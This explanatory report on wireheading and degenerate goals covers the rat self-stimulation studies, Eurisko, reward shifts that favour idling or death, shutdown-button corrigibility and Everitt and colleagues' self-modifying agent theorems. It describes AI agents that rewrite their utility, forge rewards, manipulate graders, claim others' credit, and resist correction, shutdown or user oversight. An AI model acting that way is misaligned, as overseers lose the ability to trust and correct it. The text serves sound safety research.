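# Wireheading and degenerate goals: why an agent with a changed utility function may end in inaction or permanent maximum reward

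## Reward, utility and the meaning of wireheading

In AI research, wireheading is a general term for getting a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score. Suppose a designer sets a capable general-purpose program to play chess through a text interface and rewards it for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts commands unrelated to chess, and the program finds one that replaces its utility function, the rule it uses to judge how things are going, with the line "return 1". One is the highest value the function can give, so every position, even a lost one, now gets the maximum score.

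Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use this example to ask whether an agent that can change itself would want to. The program might stop doing anything, since nothing it does can raise its score, or it might work hard to stop anyone from changing the rule back. The outcome depends on details of the design, and writers who use the word "wireheading" have often had different details in mind.

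### Agents, reward and value

In this literature, an agent is anything that, at each step, chooses an action and receives information from its environment in return. The chess program receives a description of the board and a number between 0 and 1. This number is the reward, the designer's measure of how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen so far.

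A utility function assigns a number to histories or states of the world, and the agent ranks possible outcomes by those numbers. Reward comes from outside the agent, while the utility function is part of it. The two are easily confused because they coincide in the simplest design, such as the original chess program, whose utility is just the latest reward. After the "return 1" command, the chessboard may still send zeros for lost games, but they no longer affect the program's utility because the new function does not use them.

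An agent that plans ahead also needs a way to add up numbers that arrive at different times. The usual device is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later step's reward. The value of a course of action is then the expected sum of the discounted rewards:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If γ = 0.9 and an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted sum of its rewards is V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … The terms after the first are the whole series multiplied by 0.9, so V = 1 + 0.9V and V = 10. The general formula for this reward is V = 1/(1 − γ), so an agent that discounts future rewards less, with γ = 0.99, would get 100.

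Since no single reward can exceed 1, 10 is also the highest value any policy can achieve in any environment. A single chess victory that gives a reward of 1 twenty steps from now, with no other rewards, is worth only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. However, the value of 10 is calculated with the new utility function. Under the old one, a program that has stopped trying to win has made its prospects worse. In formal models of self-rewriting agents, what the agent does depends on which of the two functions it uses.

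### The rats, and where the word comes from

The term "wireheading" reached computer science from neuroscience, by way of science fiction. In 1953 James Olds was working at McGill University with a rat that had an electrode in its brain. While the rat walked about an open enclosure, Olds pressed a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock.

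Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let the rat stimulate itself. They put it in a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal presses a lever for a reward, and each press sent a pulse through the electrode. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954) reported the result. The rats pressed up to 1,920 times an hour, according to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), a history of the idea by two researchers, which takes the figure from the original report. Some of Olds's later rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, at up to 5,000 presses an hour, according to a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. The rats received no food or water for pressing. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the current alone kept them pressing, and that Olds and Milner inferred that stimulation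 in that area was rewarding in itself.

No rats died in the 1950s experiments, according to The Next Web, but a grimmer version of the story circulates among writers on AI. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) overstates the original work by saying that the stimulation "completely displaced all interest in sex, sleep, food and water" and that the rats died early. The Next Web reports that the starvation story began as a rumour, and that a 1971 study later seemed to show animals starving themselves for the stimulation.

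More recent evidence is mixed. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) kept five rats at about 90 per cent of their free-feeding weight and let each choose between a lever for brain stimulation and a lever for sugar pellets. The rats never clearly preferred stimulation, even to a single pellet, and in some pairings they preferred the sugar. McMurray and colleagues suggest that the electrode's exact position may determine whether a rat neglects food, and that the older experiments offered ordinary chow, which is less tempting than sugar. But *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of the self-stimulation research, still describes rats as preferring stimulation to food and water.

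The experiment tested five rats in one-hour sessions and gave them a food ration afterwards, so it cannot settle what an animal would do with days of unbroken access. Self-starvation seems possible under particular conditions, but it is not what rats with electrodes generally do. The same laboratory has better evidence for a less dramatic finding, that stimulation apparently did not satiate rats as food does. In a separate group of thirteen, rats choosing between two strengths of stimulation kept responding and picked the stronger one throughout the hour. When the same rats chose between two amounts of sugar, they soon slowed down and lost their preference for the larger.

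The word "wirehead" came later, and The Next Web traces it to Larry Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy". In the decade before the story, experimenters had also put electrodes into monkeys, dolphins and psychiatric patients. Writers on AI adopted the word because a program with access to its own scoring could get a high score without doing its task, much as an electrode lets a rat get the reward signal without the eating or mating that normally produces it.

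### Three places to corrupt a score

Several links connect the event a designer cares about to the number the agent maximises, and each can fail separately. The chess program modified the last link, its own utility function. This is called utility self-modification.

The agent could have left the utility function unchanged and falsified its input, for instance by overwriting the reward in memory before the function read it. This is called reward-channel control. Its best-known theoretical model is the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

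The agent could also have tampered with the source of the reward. If the chessboard program awards the points, the agent might alter it to pay for lost games. If a person awards them, the agent might manipulate that person. Yampolskiy lists psychological and physical manipulation of the people in charge among the ways a machine could raise its reward. Everitt and colleagues treat an altered chessboard program and a forged signal alike, since in both cases an intact utility function receives a false input. The difference matters considerably for prevention, however, because encrypting the channel does not stop the agent from deceiving the grader.

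Yampolskiy offers academic cheating as a human parallel, and it can be divided in the same way. A student who breaks into the school's computer and changes a grade has forged the signal, and one who bribes the teacher has corrupted its source. A student who decides to treat every grade as a top mark would correspond to the chess program. People wouldn't call that student a cheat, which may be why some authors treat self-modification separately from the other cases.

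### Competing definitions

Everitt and colleagues reserve "wireheading" for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment, and they call the "return 1" command a hedonistic self-modification. Yampolskiy uses the word much more broadly, for any direct triggering of the reward system in place of useful action. His examples include a machine that swaps its goal for an easier one, and even a machine that endlessly repeats a simple act that brings immediate reward.

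Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, classify wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. They say that in ordinary reward hacking, the measure works as built but captures the designer's aim badly, and the agent exploits the gap. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measuring itself. This classification is consistent only if reward hacking means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend, whether or not the agent touches the measuring process. The term has that broad meaning from here on. The Next Web treats wireheading and reward hacking as synonyms. Its leading example is a program that was supposed to finish a course in a racing game but instead skidded in circles, collecting the same items over and over.

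Applied to three cases, the definitions come apart:

| Case | Everitt and colleagues | Yampolskiy | Africa and Ting | The Next Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chess program sets its utility function to "return 1" | No | Yes | Unclear: the agent changes how it computes its score, but not what it observes | Yes |
| An agent forges the reward signal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A racing program circles for points | No | Yes | No, only reward hacking | Yes |

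The disagreement matters in practice. Everitt and colleagues prove that one kind of agent will not harmfully rewrite its utility function. A reader using Yampolskiy's definition could wrongly conclude that such an agent will not wirehead. The theorem does not rule out the agent forging its reward. From here on, "wireheading" broadly means interfering with how the score is produced. This includes both utility self-modification and reward-channel control, but excludes the racing program, because its points were real.

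### Degenerate states and attractors

A degenerate state is an outcome that scores at or near the maximum but does nothing to serve the purpose of the original goal. The chess program enters such a state when its command takes effect.

The term "attractor" comes from dynamical systems, the mathematics of things that change over time by fixed rules. There it means, roughly, a set of states that a system moves toward from every starting point in some surrounding region, and then stays in. For example, a pendulum with friction ends up hanging straight down after almost any push. Writers on wireheading mostly use the word informally, without specifying the space of possible states or working out how large the surrounding region is. In this report, it means a state or goal that an agent moves toward from many starting points and, once there, has no reason to leave.

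A utility function that always returns 1 is a natural candidate for a degenerate goal that different agents might move toward. An agent built to clean kitchens and an agent built to prove theorems would both get a total of 1/(1 − γ) from it, where γ is the discount factor, because the sum doesn't depend on the original goal. This argument depends mainly on the agents judging the future by the new function. Showing that a goal is degenerate is not enough to show that agents would move toward it, since a designer who types "return 1" by mistake has built a program that starts out in a degenerate state.

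### Idleness, a maximal score and pleasure

Descriptions of wireheaded machines tend to conflate three conditions: the machine does nothing, its score is at the maximum, and it is in bliss. None of these implies another.

A utility function that gives 1 to every history ranks doing nothing level with everything else, so it allows inaction without requiring it. Everitt and colleagues describe a benign outcome, in which the agent is indifferent to being shut down, and a worse one, in which it aims only to survive so that it can keep collecting its score. They leave open which conditions lead to which. An agent can also be idle with a mediocre score, since doing nothing may be the least bad option if every available action risks a penalty. Nor does wireheading always produce inaction, as the rats that were the original wireheads pressed 1,920 times an hour.

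Pleasure is a separate matter, and it is uncertain whether the rats felt much of it. Olds took their furious pressing as a sign that the current felt good. Berridge (2018), a neuroscientist who has worked on the question, distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to pursue something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it, in his review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. Researchers estimate liking from an animal's reactions to a sweet taste, such as rhythmic tongue movements. Opioid drugs injected into certain tiny regions of a rat's brain double or triple these signs of liking. Dopamine never has this effect, though it produces intense wanting. Berridge concludes that the reward electrodes may not have caused much pleasure. He points out that when the same electrodes delivered pulses the rats had not pressed for, the rats began eating, drinking or mating, which looks more like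 appetite than contentment.

Human evidence supports the same conclusion. In one experiment that Berridge cites, cocaine users worked for infusions of the drug, and chose them over salt water, at doses too low for them to feel any effect.

If hard work for a reward does not show that a rat or a person feels pleasure, a high number in a computer's memory is even weaker evidence of it. The chess program's 1 is a quantity that its policy maximises, and a designer could rescale it to a million without changing the program's moves. Yampolskiy knew of no method for making a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense, and saw no reason to think that subtracting points would hurt one. What a program says about its feelings would not settle the question either. Berridge makes a similar point about people, remarking that talking about the feelings a sunset evokes does not prove that the speaker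 has them.

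## Changes to an objective that make doing nothing the best choice

After the "return 1" command, the chess program gains nothing by either acting or stopping. Less drastic changes can leave an agent with an objective under which some outcomes are still better than others, but doing nothing is best. Several of these changes look harmless, or even prudent, to the person making them.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976. The program looked for new ideas in whatever subject he gave it, from set theory to chip design, by altering existing concepts and testing the results. It stored its rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics, in the same form as its other concepts, so it could alter those too. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Lenat wanted this because an earlier program of his could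 not adapt its heuristics to new subjects. That program rediscovered arithmetic, but it kept using heuristics meant for sets after it had moved on to numbers, so the share of its concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent.

Eurisko's best-known success was at Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Its fleets won the American championship in 1981 and 1982. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first win, since he ran the program overnight and removed its bad heuristics each morning.

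Yampolskiy quotes Lenat as saying that he often arrived in the morning to find his program "dead". During the night it had changed the rules by which it judged its own work, so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it then met the new standard by doing nothing until morning.

Yampolskiy attributes the quotation to a 1983 work by Lenat, but *EURISKO*, Lenat's long article on the program from that year, doesn't tell the story. It may come from another of his writings or from an interview. Without the original, it is hard to say how Lenat established what had happened. Some of the "dead" programs he found silent in the morning may simply have crashed. According to his article, Eurisko introduced bugs whenever it altered the code that controlled its own running. It also found a way of corrupting basic data in Lisp, the language it was written in, and wrecked its own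 working environment.

The quotation also conflates a program that shut itself off with one that stayed on and did nothing. A program that stays on can keep earning credit for error-free work all night, but one that is off earns more only if somebody has arranged for the scoring to continue without it.

The 1983 article is a much better source for another fault. Eurisko gave each heuristic a worth between 0 and 1,000 and, other things being equal, gave priority to those with higher worth. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but at first could not see why it was so good. When they watched it run, they saw that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared.

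A later account, which Yampolskiy also quotes, calls this a "parasite" rule. The name fits because H59 could succeed only while other heuristics kept making discoveries for it to claim. H59 did no useful work, but the rest of the program kept working, so this kind of cheating did not make the whole program idle. Lenat stopped it by putting a small part of the code where the heuristics could not change it.

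Another heuristic could have done more damage. Eurisko had created a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. The rule was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to delete. Lenat attributed the program's escape to luck. If Eurisko had started with its other creations, it might have deleted much of what it had learned, and by its new standard that would have counted as an improvement.

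### Paying for an absence of errors

A numerical example can illustrate the story of the "dead" program, even if some details of the story are wrong. Suppose a program makes a discovery in 30 per cent of its working cycles and completes 20 per cent of them without an error. An idle program makes no discoveries and no errors. If a discovery is worth 1 and nothing else counts, a working cycle scores 0.3 on average and an idle cycle scores 0.

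If an error-free cycle is now also worth 1, working scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and idling scores 1.0. The program's abilities and the value of a discovery haven't changed, but idling now scores higher because an idle cycle is always error-free.

The two goals need not count equally for this to happen. If an error-free cycle is worth w, work scores 0.3 + 0.2w and idleness scores w, so the two are level when w = 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Above that, idleness wins. In general, with a discovery rate of d and an error-free rate of e, the program does better to idle whenever

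w > d/(1 − e).

The threshold is lowest for the hardest work. Lenat estimated that when Eurisko was designing three-dimensional chips, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. At that rate, and with the same 20 per cent of cycles free of errors, doing nothing becomes the best choice once an error-free cycle is worth more than 1/400 of a discovery, an amount a designer could easily consider negligible.

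Equal weights do not always make idleness the best choice, because the result also depends on how well the program works. If it made discoveries at the old rate of 30 per cent but worked without error 80 per cent of the time, work would score 1.1, more than idleness would.

Punishing errors instead of rewarding their absence makes no difference. With a penalty of 1 for each cycle that contains an error, the original program scores 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 by working and 0 by idling, so idling is still better by 0.5. Giving the bonus only in cycles that also produce a discovery does help, because an idle program then scores 0 and a working one scores at least 0.3.

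### Adding a constant to every reward

Replacing the bonus with a penalty lowered both scores by 1, so it could not change which was higher. Adding or subtracting the same amount at every step never changes the agent's choice if the agent runs for the same number of steps whatever it does. But if the agent can choose to stop existing, adding or subtracting that amount can reverse its choice.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this effect in AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that can learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. The probabilities AIXI gives to everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, the paper interprets the missing 0.03 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, after which it would observe nothing.

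They also represent death in a more familiar way, as a state with a reward of 0, and prove that the two representations are equivalent for an agent that maximises value. This is because neither missing probability nor an endless run of zeros adds anything to an expected sum of rewards.

Death is worth 0 however the designer scales the other rewards. When those rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death, but subtracting 1 from each of them makes death at least as good as any other outcome. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that an agent with rewards between −1 and 0, and full knowledge of how its environment works, will seek death.

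For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and an average reward of −0.2 per step, continuing forever is worth −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2, so death, worth 0, is better. Adding 1 to every reward raises the value of continuing to 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, which gives the same agent in the same environment a strong reason to stay alive. The constant would not affect a choice between two courses of action that both last forever, because it adds 10 to the value of each.

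Negative rewards are not a far-fetched case. Designers who want an agent to hurry often charge it a little for every step it takes. Imagine a delivery robot that loses 0.2 per step, receives 5 when it delivers its parcel, and then shuts down for good. It can also switch itself off at any time, or stand still and keep paying. With a discount factor of 0.9, its options are worth the following:

| What the robot does | Original rewards | With 1 added to every reward |
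|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off at once | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers a parcel 10 steps away | 0.44 | 7.30 |
| Delivers a parcel 20 steps away | −1.15 | 7.76 |
| Stands still for ever | −2 | 8 |

With the original rewards, the robot delivers the nearer parcel. If the only parcel is 20 steps away, it switches itself off, because the penalties along the way outweigh a reward so far in the future. Adding 1 to every reward removes the incentive to switch off but leads to another kind of inaction. The robot stands still and never delivers anything, because standing still now earns a steady reward that delivery would end.

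The theorem about seeking death assumes an agent that already knows its environment, but AIXI has to learn about its environment. An agent with only one life can't learn the value of its own death by trial and error, so it has to infer this from its model of the world. A robot trained in simulation restarts after each ending, so it may experience thousands of them and learn quite easily that an early one loses it little reward.

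### Shutdown that is worth too much

An agent that values staying on at 8 and being off at 0 has an incentive to resist being switched off. An obvious remedy is to make shutdown worth something. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2015) examined this idea in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent cooperates when its designers try to correct it or turn it off. Their model agent has a shutdown button and two utility functions. One applies if nobody presses the button, and the other, which rewards the agent for shutting down, applies if somebody does.

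It is difficult to balance the value an agent places on shutting down against the value it places on carrying on. Suppose carrying on is worth 8. If shutting down after somebody presses the shutdown button is worth 5, the agent loses 3 when that happens, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 12, the agent gains 4, so it has a reason to get the button pressed. It might press the button itself or behave so alarmingly that its operators rush to do it.

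Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 8 works only while continuing is also worth 8. If the task starts to go badly and the value of continuing falls to 6, shutdown is worth 2 more than continuing, so the agent now prefers to be shut down even though nobody has changed its objective.

The compensation therefore has to vary with the agent's prospects rather than being a fixed number. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, works this way. When someone presses the button, the agent receives the value it would have expected had nobody pressed it, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. Yampolskiy objects that an agent could get around this kind of protection through indirect actions or with the help of other agents. *Corrigibility* identifies a more basic weakness, which is that an agent indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working or to build one into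 any new agent it creates.

The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, suggest deliberately building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would have less reason to hoard resources or protect itself. If it had dangerous abilities, it would presumably use them to turn itself off, which would warn its designers with little harm done.

*Corrigibility* already raised the main objection, which is that the system might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think their approach can overcome this. But a system that can shut itself down immediately will do no work for anyone. Its designers therefore have to withhold shutdown until it has finished a task, which makes them an obstacle to its only goal. Eurisko could stay idle without anyone's help, but an agent that aims to be shut down and can't do it alone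 may be very active until it succeeds.

### Minimising surprise

An objective can also favour inaction without mentioning errors, effort or shutdown. The neuroscientist Karl Friston is the author of the free-energy principle, a theory of how brains work. According to this theory, living things act so as to keep surprise low. Surprise has an exact meaning here. If a creature's own model of the world gave an observation o the probability p(o), then the surprise of observing it is

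−log₂ p(o),

measured in bits. On a street where eight things are equally likely to happen next, each observation carries 3 bits of surprise. In a dark and silent room, the next moment is always like the last. A creature that has come to expect this gives it a probability close to 1, and its surprise is close to 0.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) addresses why animals that minimize surprise don't find a dark room and stay there. Its answer is that surprise depends on what the animal expects. An animal that expects a varied world, with food and company in it, will find a dark room very surprising and will leave. If its model gives darkness a probability of only 1 per cent, each dark moment carries about 6.6 bits of surprise, more than twice as much as a moment on the street. Staying would also make the animal hungry and cold, and its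 model treats those states as improbable too.

The reply works only if at least some of the animal's expectations stay fixed whatever it observes. An ordinary learner left in the dark for a month would come to expect darkness. Once it gave darkness a probability of 99 per cent, each dark moment would carry about 0.01 bits of surprise, and it would have good reason to stay. Evolution could have fixed the necessary expectations in animals, since those that got used to starving would have left few descendants.

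However, an expectation that no evidence can change is much like a desire. An animal that keeps "expecting" food however often it goes hungry, and acts to make the expectation come true, behaves just as if it wanted food. The reply is therefore more convincing as a defence of the theory than as guidance for a designer. A machine has not evolved the right fixed expectations, so somebody would have to choose them, which amounts to specifying its goals. A machine that minimised surprise using a model that was free to revise all its expectations would still have good reason to head for the dark room, as would an agent rewarded only for predicting its observations correctly.

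### Why inaction is so easy to reach

Doing nothing takes little effort, has nearly certain results, and is almost always possible. These advantages don't matter if an objective rewards only achievement, because an idle agent scores 0. But once the objective rewards something that idleness also provides, such as a clean record or predictable observations, the agent has to weigh any real achievement against a guaranteed score. Penalizing effort has a similar effect, because an idle agent avoids the penalty.

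Doing nothing can be the best choice by a wide or a narrow margin. If each move subtracted 0.01 from the rewritten chess program's score, perhaps to account for electricity, moving would score 0.99 and doing nothing would score 1.

Inaction is also easy to find. A useful discovery in chip design depends on many choices that all have to go right, so a search might need hundreds of attempts to find one interesting circuit, but it can reach inaction in a single step. For a program like Eurisko, which altered its own rules and kept the changes that scored well, how easily a change can be found could matter as much as its score.

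The advantages of inaction depend on nothing happening to the agent while it is idle. An animal in a dark room gets hungry, and a stopped program may have an owner who wants it running again. Eurisko's idle nights ended when Lenat came in and looked at the screen, and nothing in his account suggests that the program had prepared for this.

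## Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

Eurisko changed its standards without first predicting the consequences. An agent that plans ahead could predict what a new utility function would make it do, and several writers have argued that such an agent would keep its current one. Their argument holds for one way of planning but fails for two others, which a designer could easily build by accident.

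### The argument for keeping a goal

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave the best-known version of the argument that almost every system able to improve itself would protect its utility function from modification. A system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue it too, and even a subtle change to the goal could spoil everything the system does from then on. His *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books from a malicious arsonist. Judged by the agent's original goals, accepting the new one would be a disaster.

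Omohundro applied this reasoning to wireheading. Suppose a chess machine's utility is the number of games it will win, and it keeps a running total in memory. It could increase the total directly. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro replies that a machine with a correct model of itself would foresee a later version that spent its time increasing the counter and won no more games. Since its utility depends on winning games, it would reject the change and work to prevent it. According to the talk, increasing the number would be the right move if the designers had told the machine to make the number in memory as large as possible.

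Yampolskiy collects other arguments of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagines somebody offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so he will refuse the pill if he correctly predicts its effect. Yudkowsky calls the general claim a "folk theorem" and limits it to ordinary circumstances. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that an agent able to change its future utility function would still choose its actions by its present one, and that such a change is unlikely to serve the present one. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already made this a requirement in his design for the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code. The machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current one.

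In all these arguments the agent judges a change by its present values. If Gandhi instead considered how satisfied he would be after taking the pill, he might well accept it, since a man who wants to kill and can do so may be content. An agent's designers determine whether it judges by its present or future values, perhaps without noticing, when they decide how it adds up future utility. Intelligence and foresight don't determine this.

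### A rewrite in every action

Everitt and colleagues turned the informal argument into a model. Each action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a choice of utility function for the next step:

a = (world action, u′)

The chess program might move a knight and keep its present function u, in which case u′ = u. Or it might move the knight and install a function that always returns 1. The rewrite carries no penalty, the agent may choose any function whose values lie between 0 and 1, and it knows what it is installing. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers, because if an agent that can make any change at any moment avoids the harmful ones, the same design with fewer opportunities should be no worse.

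In a parallel version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy directly. This version covers cruder kinds of self-modification, such as a Mars rover damaging its own computer by driving into a rock. The damage changes how the rover acts from then on, even though the rover hasn't edited its goals.

Both versions assume that only the world part of an action affects the world, and that no utility function rewards or penalizes a rewrite in itself. Designers could penalize all rewrites, but this would also discourage useful ones, such as a change that lets the agent reach the same decisions faster. It may be difficult to write a penalty that deters all rewrites except the useful ones, and the model can be used to find out whether an agent needs such a penalty.

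### Three ways to value the future

To choose an action, an agent has to predict what will follow and then score it. Both steps become ambiguous when the action would rewrite the agent's utility function. The agent could predict that it will keep acting by its old policy or that it will switch to the new one, and it could score the outcome with either the old or the new utility function.

Let h be the history so far and h′ the history one step later. The agent's present policy is π, and π′ is the policy it will follow after the rewrite. Q(h, a) is the value of taking action a, V(h′, π) is the value of following π from then on, and E is the average over what the agent might observe next, weighted by its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

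Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u′(h′) + γV(h′, π)]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π′)]

The agent computes V by the same rule at every later step, so a hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Ignorant and realistic agents use u throughout. Hedonistic and ignorant agents differ only in this choice of utility function. An ignorant agent differs from a realistic one only in its prediction, because it assumes that π will keep choosing its actions whatever it does to itself. Hedonistic and realistic agents differ in both respects as the formulas are written. But Everitt and colleagues point out that their result about hedonistic agents would still hold if π′ replaced π in the hedonistic formula, so the important difference between those two is the choice of utility function.

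Suppose the chess program plays one game per step, a win is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. It currently wins half its games, so carrying on is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. After installing "return 1" it would play carelessly and win only 5 per cent. Counting from the first game after the decision, the three agents value their options as follows:

| Agent | Utility function it scores with | Policy it expects to follow | Keeping u | Installing "return 1" |
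|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change and the realistic agent refuses it. The ignorant agent has no preference, since it expects to keep winning half its games either way.

The 5 per cent is an assumption. "Return 1" ranks all moves equally, so it does not require bad play, and an altered program that happened to keep playing well would still win half its games. A realistic agent that predicted this would be indifferent to the rewrite, because it avoids the rewrite only to prevent lost games, not to preserve the old function for its own sake.

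A few years before this model appeared, Heinisch drew a similar distinction in *Universal agents and utility functions*, while working on AIXI, the idealised learner from the previous section. She described three agents. One corresponds to the ignorant agent, another to the hedonistic agent, and the third judges everything by the utility function it will have at the end of its life. She tested them on the Simpleton Gambit, devised by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in 2011, in which an agent is offered maximal utility forever if it becomes a simpleton that always takes the same action. The third agent always accepts. The hedonistic agent accepts if its immediate loss, measured by its present function, is smaller than its later gain.

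Heinisch nevertheless favoured the hedonistic agent, because the ignorant one makes plans that it will predictably abandon, and she invited readers to find flaws in her choice. One commenter proposed the realistic agent, which uses its present utility function to judge the future but knows that a different function may determine its later actions. Heinisch, a specialist, had compared the options carefully and still left this one out, which suggests that designers will not arrive at it automatically.

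### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove one result about each agent. By Theorem 14, a policy that installs "return 1" at every step is optimal for the hedonistic agent, whatever has happened so far and whatever the agent does in the world. No utility function in the model can give more than 1 at any step, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is exactly what always installing "return 1" achieves.

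Under the theorem, other choices can be as good as the rewrite. A program certain to win every game would already be worth 10 at γ = 0.9, so it would gain nothing by rewriting its utility function. Real tasks rarely offer such certainty, so hedonistic agents will nearly always have something to gain and will tend to adopt "return 1", whatever their original goals. The proof doesn't specify the part of the action that affects the world, so it doesn't determine whether the agent becomes inactive after the rewrite.

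Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent assigns equal value to two policies that behave identically except for making different modifications at one step. The agent predicts the same future for both, because it assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions, and it scores that future with the same function. It may therefore make any modification or none. It has no incentive to wirehead, but also none to avoid a command that would wreck it. Everitt and colleagues expect this fault in agents whose designers treated the agent as separate from the world and unaffected by its own actions.

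Theorem 16 shows, reassuringly, that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will act as well as the original, judged by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy is still optimal, and consider a successor that would do worse than the original policy after at least one possible observation. Installing this successor does not change the probabilities of the next observation, because the world does not react to the rewrite. The successor never does better than the original policy, and the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so installing the successor has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy. An optimal policy would therefore not install it. The next policy must also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the one after that.

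Even a tiny flaw rules out a successor. For example, a successor might play as well as the chess program except that it always loses after a rare opening that comes up once in 1,000 games. The flaw lowers its average from 0.5 to 0.4995 and its value from 5 to 4.995, so a perfect realistic agent rejects it.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, which is also true for ignorant agents. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. It applies only to situations the agent can reach, so a successor might still behave badly in circumstances that its own choices will never bring about.

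Everitt and colleagues concede that it is nearly a tautology to say a realistic agent performs well, because they measure performance by the original utility function, which is exactly what such an agent maximises. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows designers that they have to build an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and scores them by its current utility function.

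### When the present function is wrong

By Theorem 16, a realistic agent keeps its original utility function whether or not the designers specified it correctly. If the agent values the wrong thing, it will resist a correction just as it would resist a harmful change. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot whose owner wants it to play checkers too. The robot resists because checkers would take time away from chess.

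This resistance can defeat methods for getting the goal right gradually. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers intend the agent's utility function to develop as it learns what people want, a realistic agent will prefer to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. It may also switch off a routine that makes it try unfamiliar actions, since experiments usually lower its expected utility in the short run.

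One response is to let the agent judge by its present function without planning for how that function may change. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for agents whose reward comes from a program, the reward function, that the agent or its user can alter. Reinforcement learning is the standard method for training an agent with rewards. If R₂ is the reward function in force at step 2 and s₂ the state of the world at that step, an ordinary reinforcement learner at step 1 maximises

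R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + R₄(s₄) + …

It can raise this sum by tampering with R₂ and its successors. The proposed remedy is to have the agent score every predicted state with the function it has now:

R₁(s₂) + R₁(s₃) + R₁(s₄) + …

They call this current-reward-function optimisation, and suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet the problem and solve it this way. Changing R₂ no longer raises the sum directly, but it still affects what the agent will do at step 2. The designers have to decide whether the agent takes that into account. An agent that does corresponds to the realistic agent. An agent that plans as if R₁ would guide all its later actions corresponds to the ignorant agent, which now looks more useful than it did in 2016.

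The difference appears in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. According to Everitt and colleagues, an optimal ordinary learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that plans for later changes to the reward function avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores later changes has no reason to use the reward squares or avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

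Ignoring future changes has a price, which another example from the discussion of Heinisch's essay makes plain. An agent sends A or B, then sends A or B again. Between the two choices, a program it cannot stop will alter its payoffs:

| Choices | Original payoff | Payoff after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

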